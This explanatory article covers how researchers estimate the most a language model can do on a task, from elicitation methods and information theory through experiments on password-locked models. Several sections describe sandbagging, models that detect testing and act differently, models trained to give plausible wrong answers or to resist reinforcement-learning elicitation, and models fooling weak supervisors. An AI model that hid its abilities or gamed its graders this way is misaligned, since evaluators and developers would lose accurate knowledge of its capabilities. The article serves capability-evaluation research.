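# Estimating the Upper Bound of What a Model Knows About a Task

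## What a model knows, what it shows and how a ceiling is estimated

A large language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Training on very large amounts of text sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine each continuation. Engineers don't write a model's abilities into those weights by hand, so nobody has a list of what it can do. Developers, governments and outside researchers find out by giving it tasks and scoring the answers.

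A model's score depends heavily on how evaluators set up the task. On CyberSecEval 2, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. Project Naptime then gave the same model new scaffolding, meaning the tools and software through which a model works on a task. With it, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them with several. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, cite the case as a warning about any test that a model fails.

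Researchers use the word elicitation for any procedure meant to bring out an ability a model already has, without teaching it the task. An elicited score is the performance a particular procedure obtains. Latent knowledge is what a model could use to perform a task with its present weights, whether or not it shows this knowledge in ordinary use. The term doesn't imply that the model believes or understands anything. An estimated ceiling is an elicited score, or an extrapolation from several, that someone treats as the most the model could do.

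Companies and governments rely partly on tests of ability when they decide whether to release a model, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Several developers have published frameworks that tie safeguards to ability thresholds. For example, if a model can meaningfully help a novice make a biological weapon, the developer must add security and monitoring. A model that appears to fall short of the threshold can be released with lighter protection. In 2025 some developers applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution because they could not rule out that further testing would show their new models had reached the threshold.

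### Exhibited, possessed and hidden ability

Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) offer what they call informal definitions in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, since they knew of no rigorous ones. A model exhibits an ability if it produces high-quality answers across a representative set of inputs. It possesses the ability if some "reasonable" prompt would lead it to do so. The ability is hidden from a developer or an auditor if such a prompt exists but that party does not know it. An ability can therefore be hidden from an auditor but known to a user who happened to find such a prompt.

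The word "reasonable" in the definition rules out prompts that themselves supply the ability. If the task is to translate single French words into English, a tester may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt, because the model would then need only to look words up. Ten translated words mostly show the model what sort of answer the tester wants, while ten thousand are a dictionary. The definition does not settle the cases in between, so two careful testers could draw the line in different places. Models do learn from material in their prompts, and Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model lacking one component of a dangerous skill might acquire it that way.

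As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, the definition also excludes abilities that only fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) brings out, though anyone who holds the weights could exploit them. It covers only what people could get from a model through prompts. Latent knowledge is broader because it includes whatever the present weights already support, whether or not a prompt can reach it.

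The meaning of "present" in that sentence depends on where the tester draws the model's boundary. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, describes two options. If the model is just its weights, a prompt or a tool's output is only another input, while fine-tuning produces a different model. If the model is the whole deployed system, including its prompt template, tools and settings, changing any of these produces a different system. GPT-4 Turbo's figures of 5% and 71% therefore belong to the same model under the first definition but to two different systems under the second, and some of the credit for the higher figure may then belong to the tools.

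### Four ways to estimate a ceiling

One way to estimate the ceiling is to train the model on questions with correct answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), then measure its accuracy on held-out questions. This requires the correct answers and either the model's weights or a developer's fine-tuning service. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) called this accuracy the "strong ceiling performance" and said it should intuitively correspond to "everything the strong model knows". They used it as the top of a scale for measuring how much of a strong model's ability a weaker supervisor can bring out.

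In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict something from a model's internal states, the lists of numbers the model computes on the way to an output. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether an answer to a factual question was correct. For each new question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured the share of pairs in which the probe scored the right answer higher. Probing requires answers already marked right or wrong. It also requires access to the internal states, so outsiders can normally probe only models with downloadable weights.

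Prompting changes the text given to the model but not its weights. Testers reword the instruction, ask for step-by-step reasoning or add worked examples, and report the score under the best prompt they found. They should measure that score again on new questions, because the prompt that does best among many on one set of questions does so partly by luck. Prompting only involves sending text to the model and reading the reply, so ordinary users can do it too.

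Repeated sampling means asking a model the same question many times, say 100. The answers can differ because the software running the model usually draws each token at random from the model's probabilities. Testers may count the question as solved if any of the 100 answers is right, a measure called pass@k (here k is 100). Or they may have a selector, such as a probe or a second model, choose one answer to submit, which is called best-of-n. Ordinary access to the model is enough, but the method takes more computing, and pass@k also requires a way to recognise a right answer.

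### An invented example

Suppose a tester tries all of these methods on one model, using 1,000 short-answer chemistry questions. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Procedure | Score | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Ask plainly | 60% | The model's one answer is right |
| Add worked examples to the prompt | 68% | The model's one answer is right |
| Fine-tune on correct answers to other questions | 75% | The retrained model's one answer is right |
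| Train a probe and offer it two answers | 85% | The right answer scores above the wrong one |
| Draw 100 samples | 90% | At least one of the 100 answers is right |

The 90% score doesn't show that the model knows 90% of the chemistry, because a question counts the same whether one of its 100 samples was right or 99 were. If the questions had been multiple choice with four options, a program that guessed at random 100 times per question would have scored practically 100% without knowing any chemistry. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) excludes lucky guesses by setting two thresholds on the probability of a correct answer. A task counts as impossible for the model below a tiny threshold, and as reliably solvable only above a much higher one. If the tester required half of the 100 samples to be right, the 90% might well drop back to about 60%.

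The value of the 90% also depends on whether the user can tell a right answer from a wrong one. A student without an answer key has no way to choose among 100 candidate answers. An attacker trying to break into a program can run each attempt and see whether it works, so for the attacker one success in 100 is close to a real ability. GPT-4 Turbo got its perfect score over several attempts on this kind of task, where each attempt can be checked.

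The probe's 85% comes from yet another kind of test, in which random guessing would score 50%. If the probe identified the right answer on some questions and guessed on the others, it must have identified about 700 of 1,000, because those 700 plus half of the remaining 300 make 850. After that rough correction the probe scores 70%, below the fine-tuned model. The score would also depend on the choice of wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues took theirs from the model's own samples, because wrong answers picked at random are often too easy to reject.

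Being able to pick out the right answer doesn't mean being able to produce it. On 9% of their questions, Gekhman and colleagues' probe ranked the true answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had not generated it once in 1,000 samples, and the researchers had to add it to the list themselves. In a post about their password experiments, Roger and Greenblatt make the related point that a tester can sometimes estimate an ability, for instance from multiple-choice questions, without being able to get the model to do the actual task.

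The remaining figure, 75%, looks most like a ceiling because the model gives one answer per question without an answer key, but training has changed the model's weights. Some of the 150 questions gained over the plain test may reflect only a change in format, if the original model wrote a compound's common name where the tester wanted its formula. Others may reflect chemistry that the model already knew but did not show, and the rest may reflect chemistry that it learned from the training examples. The accuracy would be 75% for any mix of these. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains that a latent ability and an absent one can give the same score before training, and that accuracy can rise with more training data whether training brings out an old ability or teaches a new one. The paper proposes measuring how much usable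 information, in bits, the model absorbs from the training answers.

Together, these procedures may reach more than 75% of the questions. Suppose the model got 50 of the 680 questions it had answered correctly with worked examples wrong after fine-tuning. Adding those 50 to the 750 it got right after fine-tuning gives 800 questions answered correctly under at least one procedure, though neither procedure alone scored 80%. The model's latent knowledge might cover fewer than 750 questions if the fine-tuning taught it some chemistry, or more than 900 if nobody has yet found the best prompt.

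### Two errors in opposite directions

Each method of estimating a ceiling can miss ability that the model has, or credit the model with ability that the procedure added. Greenblatt and colleagues note that fine-tuning may fail to carry over from the training examples to the rest of the task, and that a very large run may teach the model something new. A probe may be too simple to read information that the internal states contain, or it may learn the task from its own training labels. A search over prompts may stop before it finds the right wording, or it may find a prompt that supplies knowledge the model lacked. Sampling misses answers that the model can recognise but almost never generates, and it counts lucky hits as ability.

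If testers miss a dangerous ability, the developer may release the model with too little protection. If they overestimate the model's abilities, the developer may guard against a danger that the model does not pose, and researchers who compare other methods against the estimate will judge those methods too harshly.

An ability that a procedure added can still indicate a real risk, however. When anyone can download the weights, an attacker can run the same fine-tuning as the tester, so the score after training is the one that matters, wherever the ability came from. The origin still affects who could obtain the ability. Donoway and colleagues note that a person with few resources may be able to bring out a latent ability with very little data, whereas teaching a new one requires more information, which makes it a higher and more predictable barrier. Barnett and Thiergart add that testers concerned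 with misuse need only find the abilities that human attackers could find, while an AI system acting on its own might use abilities that no human had managed to elicit.

### Why a success proves more than a failure

A model possesses an ability if some reasonable prompt makes it exhibit that ability. A tester can therefore show that the ability is present by finding one such prompt, but showing that it is absent would require ruling out every reasonable prompt, including those nobody has thought of. Barnett and Thiergart say that no principled method exists for telling whether testers are getting a model's best performance, and conclude that tests set lower bounds on ability but not upper bounds. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic AI evaluation, says that a statement about what a model can do is really a statement about a testing configuration unless it includes how the testers tried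 to get the model to do it.

Even when a model succeeds, the tester has to check that it does so repeatedly, that it has not memorised the test and that the prompt did not give the answer away. A success after fine-tuning is evidence about the fine-tuned model, and applying the conclusion to the original model requires a further argument. Barnett and Thiergart also warn against generalising a score from one setting to another. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on more questions of the same kind, but the score may not predict how well it would carry out a real attack, which is a different task from answering set questions.

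Failing to find an ability is still evidence that the model lacks it, and the evidence is stronger when the procedure is more likely to find abilities that are present. If a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and a procedure that detects such abilities 90% of the time and never reports an absent one finds nothing, the chance falls to about 9%. With a detection rate of only 50%, it falls to 33%. Researchers can measure the detection rate on password-locked models, which they train to perform well only when the prompt contains a password, so they know which abilities are hidden.

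A rate measured that way may not hold for a model that is sandbagging (performing below its ability on a test, strategically or because of its training). According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models increasingly detect when they are being tested, and may then behave differently from how they would in use. Mahran argues formally that no amount of behavioural testing can show that a model lacks an ability unless the tester assumes that the model is cooperating.

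## What theory says about upper bounds

A ceiling is the best score that any procedure in a given set would get from a model, and how informative it is depends on the set. With only one prompt in the set, the ceiling is just the model's score with that prompt. Good and bad models have much the same ceiling if the set includes every possible prompt or allows unlimited sampling, training or probe power. The reason differs by method, and researchers have worked it out most fully for probes.

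### What the internal states contain

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If a label Y takes two values equally often, its uncertainty, or entropy H(Y), is 1 bit. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing X, and the mutual information I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X) is the reduction. This definition assumes an observer who knows the true probabilities and can carry out any calculation. Such an observer can't learn more about Y by processing X, because I(f(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y) for any function f. This result is called the data-processing inequality. For example, software that sharpens a blurred photograph of a number plate adds no information about the plate, because an unlimited observer could have read at least as much from the blurred photograph.

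Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, applied the inequality to BERT, a language model that turns each sentence into a list of vectors, and to grammatical labels such as noun and verb. The vectors are a fixed function of the sentence, so they hold no more information about the label than the sentence does. If no two sentences share the same vectors, the sentence can in principle be recovered from them, so it holds no more information about the label than they do. The two amounts are then equal for any label.

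Pimentel and colleagues had to assume that no two sentences share vectors. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved a version of this for decoder-only transformers, the design behind most current language models. If the weights start from an ordinary random distribution, then after any finite number of standard training steps, two different prompts give different states at the last token with probability 1. They also compared the states for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two alike. Their algorithm rebuilt prompts from the states of GPT-2 Small by trying candidate tokens until one reproduced the observed state. It recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds each on average, but it needed the states at every position. The last state alone identifies the prompt in theory, but Nikolaou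 and colleagues leave recovering it efficiently to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) likewise treats the text as determined by the states but hard to compute from them efficiently.

Suppose a tester trained an unrestricted probe on the 1,000 chemistry questions from the invented example. The probe could recover each question from the model's states and then work out the answer itself. Its score would show how far chemistry questions determine their answers. The score would be just as high for a model never trained on chemistry, or even one with random weights, since the theorem also covers untrained networks. Pimentel and colleagues accepted this consequence, writing that a perfect probe gives insight into language and not into the representations. They also dismissed the common worry that an accurate probe may merely have learned the task, because in terms of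 mutual information, learning the task is no different from reading the answer from the states. Researchers who want to estimate mutual information should use the most accurate probe they can train, since a weaker one gives a looser lower bound.

The problem remains when researchers intervene on the network instead of only reading it. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm, match its variables to parts of a network's internal states, overwrite those parts with values from a different input, and check whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex. The paper also reports a perfect match for language models with random weights, on a task that requires identifying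 which person in a sentence receives something.

### Information that a limited observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replaced the unlimited observer with a limited one. Their definition starts from a set V of allowed predictors. Each predictor takes an observation x, or nothing at all, and returns a probability for every possible label. If it gave the correct label probability q, its cost is −log₂ q bits: nothing for certainty, 1 bit for 50%, 2 bits for 25%. H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cost that predictors in V can reach when they see X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest they can reach when they see nothing. The V-information is the saving:

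I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Every set V must include predictors that ignore x, so the saving is never negative. When V contains all possible functions, V-information equals mutual information. With a smaller V, processing x can increase V-information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text does, but a reader without the key learns almost nothing about the topic until someone decrypts the message.

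Two coin flips are enough to show the full effect. Let a and b be independent fair flips, written as 0 or 1, and let the label be their exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Together, a and b determine the label, so their mutual information with it is 1 bit. A linear observer computes a score w₁a + w₂b + c, with any weights, and converts it into a probability that the label is 1. A score of zero gives 50%, and higher scores give higher probabilities.

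| a | b | Label | Linear score | Score it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | c | Below 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w₂ + c | Above 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w₁ + c | Above 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w₁ + w₂ + c | Below 0 |

The scores in the two rows with label 0 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2c, and so do the scores in the two rows with label 1. To get all four rows right, this sum would have to be negative for label 0 and positive for label 1, which is impossible. Any confidence that helps in some rows therefore hurts in others, and a confident mistake adds more loss than an equally confident correct answer removes. The linear observer does best by setting all its weights to zero and answering 50% every time, for a loss of 1 bit. An observer that sees nothing does equally well, so the V-information is 0 bits. Robosathi's tutorial *XOR Problem* gets the same result with least squares, where the best-fitting linear function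 has zero weights and outputs 0.5 for every input.

One layer of a network can compute h = a + b − 2·max(0, a + b − 1), which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 in the four rows. A linear observer of h can use the score 20h − 10 to assign nearly all the probability to the right label in every row. Larger weights bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so this observer gains 1 bit. The mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the layer, so the layer changes only how much of that information a linear observer can use.

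Even for a fixed observer, the ceiling depends on the scoring metric. On XOR, a linear observer of the two raw bits has an accuracy ceiling of 75%, well above the 50% of blind guessing. It reaches that ceiling with the linear rule "answer 1 unless both bits are 0", which gets three of the four rows right. If the score is measured in bits of information instead, the same observer gains nothing over guessing.

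### How strong the observer should be

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, accepted Pimentel and colleagues' theorem but drew a different conclusion from it, that "estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing." Suppose someone gave every possible sentence its own number. The number would have as much mutual information with the sentence's grammar as BERT's vectors have, but it would be useless for finding the verb. BERT's processing makes the verb easier to find, and Hewitt and colleagues want probes to measure that improvement. They treat the choice of a set of predictors as a hypothesis about how the network encodes something. Pimentel and colleagues also ended by urging researchers to define ease of extraction, so the two groups disagree less about what is worth measuring than about whether mutual information measures it.

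V-information does not determine which set of predictors to choose, and Hewitt and colleagues say the reasons for the choice must come from outside the theory. For latent knowledge, the natural observer is the rest of the model. A probe more powerful than the model's later layers may find information the model cannot use, and a weaker probe may miss information those layers do use. An attacker who plans to train on the internal states is a stronger observer, so the upper bound for that attacker is higher.

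V-information also assumes that the observer has already found the best predictor in its set. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, drop this assumption. Their observer starts with prior beliefs, updates them on N labelled examples, and is then scored on its predictions. With no examples, such a probe gains nothing from the internal states. With unlimited examples, its gain approaches the V-information, or the full mutual information if its beliefs can match the truth. In between, the gain can be negative. In the simplest version of one of their examples, an observer wrongly believes that two unrelated fair coins agree two times in three. Seeing the first coin raises its average log loss on the second from 1 bit to about 1.08. This kind of upper bound varies with the amount of data, which makes it similar to Donoway and colleagues' proposal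 to count the bits a model absorbs in training.

### Prompts, samples and training without limits

A model's score with the best possible prompt can overstate what the model knows, because the prompt can supply the knowledge. For a fixed test of 1,000 questions, a prompt could simply contain the answer key. Banning answer keys doesn't solve the problem, because a prompt can also contain a method for working out the answers. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and it shall be given* that a single transformer of fixed size can compute any computable function if it receives the right prompt. The prompt encodes a program, which the transformer executes step by step, writing intermediate results into its output. The same finite prompt works for inputs of any length, so it cannot be a list of answers. Qiu and colleagues designed this transformer for the purpose and assumed exact arithmetic,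 so their theorem doesn't show that any commercial model can do the same. But with the right prompts, their transformer can do everything a computer can, even though its weights contain only the means to run programs and whoever writes the prompt must already know how to solve the task.

Sampling has a simpler version of the same defect. If a model gets a question right with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which approaches 1 for any p above zero. Language models normally give every token some probability, so with enough samples every finite answer eventually appears, including the right one. A 20-token answer in which each token has a chance of 1 in 1,000 appears about once in 10⁶⁰ samples, but short answers appear much sooner. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie et al., 2025) tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on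 probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. With 8,192 samples per problem, the model solved all of them, as blind guessing among the 30 values would have. *INFUSER* (2026) excludes pure multiple-choice tests from its pass@k results for this reason.

Dragoi and colleagues propose a measure, Cover@τ, that makes the required reliability explicit. It is the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ on each attempt. If one model has a 50% chance on every problem, and another always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, both score 50% on a single attempt. With ten attempts, the first scores 99.9% and the second still scores 50%. At τ = 0.8, however, the first model's coverage is 0% and the second's is 50%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's coverage, averaged over five kinds of maths problem, was 15% at τ = 0.2 and 1% at τ = 0.8. Pass@k is a weighted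 average of coverage over all values of τ, and the weight moves towards τ = 0 as k grows.

Unlimited training can teach a model a task it had no ability in. If training can change every weight by any amount, the starting weights eventually stop mattering, and the architecture and training data determine the upper bound. Classical information theory does little to separate what training added from what was there before. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) discusses AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play from the rules of its games alone. Because the rules and the learning algorithm are both short, classical accounts imply that AlphaZero learned almost nothing. By that standard, a program that contains the rules of chess already contains the best move in every position. The paper instead measures the structure that an observer with limited computing power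 can extract from data, and by this measure computation can create information.

### Stating the limits

A useful upper bound therefore has to specify an observer, a budget and a search procedure. The search procedure matters separately from the budget because a tester may run a million prompts and still miss the one that works. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) includes some of these limits in its definition of a capability. A model has the capability if its average score, over a stated distribution of questions and a stated distribution of prompts, is well above a baseline and survives small changes of wording. A single prompt that contains the answer key has little effect on this average. But an ability that only one rare prompt brings out also has little effect on it, which is the case a safety tester most needs to catch.

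Allowing more procedures can raise the maximum score but never lower it. A score measured under tight limits is therefore a lower bound on the maximum under looser ones, and the maximum measured with 100 samples is not an upper bound on what someone could get with 10,000. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that protective measures must go beyond the abilities a test has demonstrated, by a margin nobody can be certain of. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests testing with a stand-in adversary at least as dangerous as the real ones, but notes that a developer who has released a model's weights probably cannot build one that represents all the researchers who might improve the model.

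Mahran proves that a grader's verdict cannot depend on a distinction the grader cannot perceive, so a model that perceives finer distinctions can answer as though it did not. Giving the model better tools or harder questions does not help with this, but a more discerning grader may. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), like other theoretical work, shows that under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone can in principle hide an ability from every efficient test.

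### Limits set by the task

A model can also score below 100% because some questions do not have a single correct answer. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 chemistry questions have two equally good readings, and the person who wrote the answer key chose between them by tossing a coin. A perfect chemist would score about 950, and no elicitation method could be expected to get a higher score from any model.

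Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, expresses this limit as R* = I(X; Y)/H(Y), the share of the uncertainty about the answer that the input can remove. If the answer consists of two coin flips and the input shows one of them, R* is one half. By the data-processing inequality, no model can exceed R*, whatever its size. R* is 1 for arithmetic and formal proofs, where the input determines the answer. Where R* is below 1, Majumdar divides the shortfall into a part that more context would remove, such as a missing software specification or another medical test, and a subjective part that no context would remove, as in creative writing.

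R* describes the task, so it is the same whether or not a model knows the subject. Majumdar counts factual questions among the tasks that more context would help, because the prompt may lack the relevant facts. But a trained model may hold those facts in its weights, and R* does not measure whether it does.

The two kinds of limit are easy to confuse after fine-tuning. If the person who wrote the answer key had always picked the more common reading instead of tossing a coin, a model could learn that habit from the training examples and score up to 1,000. The last 50 points would come from learning how one person reads ambiguous questions, but they would look like chemistry knowledge that training had brought out.

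## Experiments on models with a known hidden ability

Researchers try to bring out a password-locked model's hidden ability without the password, then compare the result with the model's score when the password is in the prompt. A tester who fine-tunes an ordinary model has no such score to check the result against.

Suppose a model solves 30% of a set of problems without the password and 60% with it. A method that raises the score to 54% without the password has recovered 24 of the 30 hidden percentage points, or 80%. Performance gap recovered (PGR) is a similar fraction that uses the strong ceiling as the top of its scale. The score with the password also confirms that the ability is still in the weights. Without that check, a low score could mean that the training had destroyed the ability.

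### One demonstration can be enough

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced this design in 2024. They trained open models, each with about 7 billion weights, to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained the password. The four main tasks were writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what is wrong with a faulty program, and answering multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. All but MMLU require the model to write a long answer.

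On the long-answer tasks, fine-tuning on one good demonstration (a problem with a worked answer) often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than 4. One worked solution can't teach a model to program, so nearly all of that gain must have come from ability already in the weights. Recovering performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest this is because multiple-choice examples are less informative and easier to memorise. The correct choice among four options carries at most 2 bits, whereas a page of code shows the language, the format and the standard of work the tester wants.

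The recovery also spread beyond the demonstrated problems. Training on one branch of mathematics restored performance on the others. When a model was locked on both code and mathematics, training on demonstrations of one raised its score on the other, even when each had its own password. On MMLU, the spread was less even and depended on the subject.

Part of the effect may come from fine-tuning disturbing the lock. When the researchers fine-tuned the locked models on the weak model's poor answers, correctness rose slightly on two of the four tasks. The rise was too small to explain more than a fraction of the main result, but it shows that a score can go up after training for reasons unrelated to the quality of the training answers.

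### Correct answers that did not recover everything

Fine-tuning worked less well when the demonstrations were poor. Greenblatt and colleagues replaced the good answers with answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. However many of these demonstrations the locked models received, they scored higher than Llama 7B but often far below their own scores with the password. Testers of dangerous abilities may likewise have no better source of answers than a weaker model. Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3 for weapons-related and cyber abilities included fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model. Greenblatt and colleagues say their result weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from such tests.

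Fine-tuning on good answers can also fail to recover a model's full ability, as it did on the task of explaining faulty code. The researchers built this task by having GPT-4 introduce an error into a working program and write down what was wrong. A model's explanation counted as correct if its meaning, as measured by a separate text-comparison model, was close enough to GPT-4's. Fine-tuning on a few of these reference explanations, which were correct by construction, raised the score quickly. But the score then levelled off well below the one the model reached with the password, even when more references were added.

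The probable reason is how the researchers produced the hidden ability. They trained the unlocked model with reinforcement learning (RL), rewarding it for good explanations, which worked better than imitating the references. When they fine-tuned the locked model on the RL-trained model's explanations, its score came very close to the known ability. The weights and the task were the same in both cases, so the difference came from which correct answers the model had to imitate. It apparently could not reproduce GPT-4's explanations well, but it could reproduce those of a model built from the same starting weights.

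A researcher who measured the strong ceiling for this task by fine-tuning on the reference explanations would have set it below an ability the model already had. The training results would not have revealed the mistake, because the score rose fast and then flattened, as it would have if the model had reached its limit.

### Rewards in place of demonstrations

A tester who can't write a good answer may still be able to recognise one. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore tried several forms of RL in which the locked model produced answers and the only feedback was whether each was correct. In one form, expert iteration, the model wrote 640 answers per round and the researchers fine-tuned it on the best 64. They repeated this for 50 rounds, which required 32,000 graded answers, while a single demonstration was often enough for supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

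Expert iteration and a related method recovered most of the hidden performance on writing code and on explaining faulty code. They did worse on mathematics. The locked model was imitating Pythia-1B, a small model that is very bad at mathematics, so it seldom produced a correct solution that training could reinforce. When the researchers locked a model to produce random tokens instead, RL recovered almost none of the hidden performance. Starting with a few medium-quality demonstrations often helped, because the model then produced more correct answers from the start. RL therefore fails when the initial success rate is near zero, even if the model has the ability and the grading is perfect.

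### A supervisor weaker than the model

The researchers in those experiments could grade reliably because they had tests or reference answers for every problem. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026), by Ryd and colleagues, examined the harder case in which nobody available can grade reliably. According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally*, one team trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b to give plausible wrong answers in up to 90% of cases when instructed to. A second team tried to recover the model's real performance on Olympiad mathematics, science questions and programming. It had only ten verified answers and a weaker model for supervision, either GPT-4o-mini or the even weaker Llama 3.1-8B.

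SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers recovered between 85% and 94% of the model's normal performance. When Llama 3.1-8B supplied the answers instead, recovery on mathematics fell to 40%. SFT on just the ten verified answers recovered 83% to 99%, which agrees with the earlier finding that a few good demonstrations can recover much of a hidden ability.

RL alone failed almost every time. When a weak supervisor gave the rewards, the model learned to write wrong answers that the supervisor accepted, so reward rose but accuracy did not. On Olympiad mathematics, nearly all RL runs produced no real gain. When the ten verified answers were the only source of reward, the model could not fool the supervisor, but it so rarely tried a correct answer that RL had nothing to reinforce. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found more generally in *Exploration Hacking* that developers can train models to resist elicitation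 by RL, although SFT on good examples restored the hidden ability in their experiments.

SFT on the weak supervisor's answers followed by RL worked best, recovering 88% to 99% of the model's ability even with Llama 3.1-8B as the supervisor. According to The Decoder, SFT broke the model's habit of answering wrongly, and RL could then reward the correct answers that began to appear. A tester who used only RL would have concluded that the model was poor at Olympiad mathematics, and SFT alone with the weakest supervisor recovered less than half of its ability.

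These results assume that the model behaves the same way during training and deployment. When the researchers gave the model cues that let it tell the two apart, recovery with the weakest supervisor fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, the RL stage partly undid the progress from SFT because the model learned to answer correctly in training while still underperforming in deployment. Recovery estimates based on answers sampled during training would therefore have been too high. A developer can reduce this risk by using the same prompts, formats and settings in both phases, but has to know which differences the model can detect.

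### Prompting, steering and fine-tuning compared

The experiments described so far all changed the model's weights. In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, in which testers alter a model's internal states while it runs, usually by adding a fixed list of numbers to them. They used ordinary password-locked models and models with a lock meant to be harder to undo. According to Le, Tan and Williams-King's summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both bring out the hidden ability on multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked on writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning wherever testers have the access it requires.

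Le and colleagues then showed that whether steering failed depended on how it was done. They measured the model's internal states along one direction that separates honest from underperforming behaviour. In one small model, the value averaged about −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it was unlocked. As they raised the value from the locked level towards the unlocked one, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way, then rose sharply. A tester who tried only a few moderate increases could therefore easily conclude that the ability is absent. Setting the value directly to its honest level recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on eleven password-locked models, about as much as fine-tuning did. It also recovered 94% and 99% on two of the models that Hofstätter and colleagues had released, but only 44% on a third.

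This method uses the password, which an outside tester usually wouldn't have. To learn the honest level, Le and colleagues ran the model with the password and recorded its internal states. Two to five pairs of recordings were enough, and recordings made on school science questions also worked on questions about hazardous biology. When they tried the method without the password, recovery fell to about 28%.

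Fine-tuning is not always the most effective method, either. Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, tested four methods on both kinds of locked model from *The Elicitation Game*. Two methods change only the text, either by putting five worked examples in the prompt or by writing the first words of the model's answer for it. The other two are SFT of all the weights and SFT of a small added set of weights. The table gives the accuracy after each method, with SFT results averaged over five runs.

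| Locked model | Five examples in prompt | First words supplied | SFT, all weights | SFT, added weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password lock, base model | 58% | 57% | 28% | 39% |
| Password lock, chat model | 51% | 50% | 18% | 21% |
| Harder lock, base model | 27% | 61% | 58% | 55% |
| Harder lock, chat model | 28% | 25% | 29% | 34% |

On the two password-locked models, both prompting methods beat both kinds of fine-tuning by a wide margin. One explanation is that fine-tuning had too little data. Niyigaba and colleagues say SFT needs few demonstrations, and some of their comparisons used as few as four, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had needed a few hundred for multiple-choice questions. SFT was also unstable. Its 28% average had a standard deviation of 17 points across runs, so a single run could have given almost any result from very poor to fairly good.

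The ranking changed again for models that underperformed because of an instruction in the prompt. On MMLU, Qwen3-32B scored 73% with five examples and 64% with full SFT, while Mistral-24B scored 16% with five examples and 68% with full SFT. No single method gave the highest score for every model, so a ceiling estimated with only one method could be too low by tens of percentage points.

Le and colleagues also found a case in which every method they tried failed. When they rebuilt the harder lock on their own model, neither their method nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the gap, even though the model scored within 4 points of the original when given the password. On a released model with the harder lock, their method seemed to recover 89% of the gap when they checked only which answer letter the model favoured. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and they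 estimated genuine recovery at 35%, so the multiple-choice score had greatly overstated how usable the ability was.

### An audit of five unknown models

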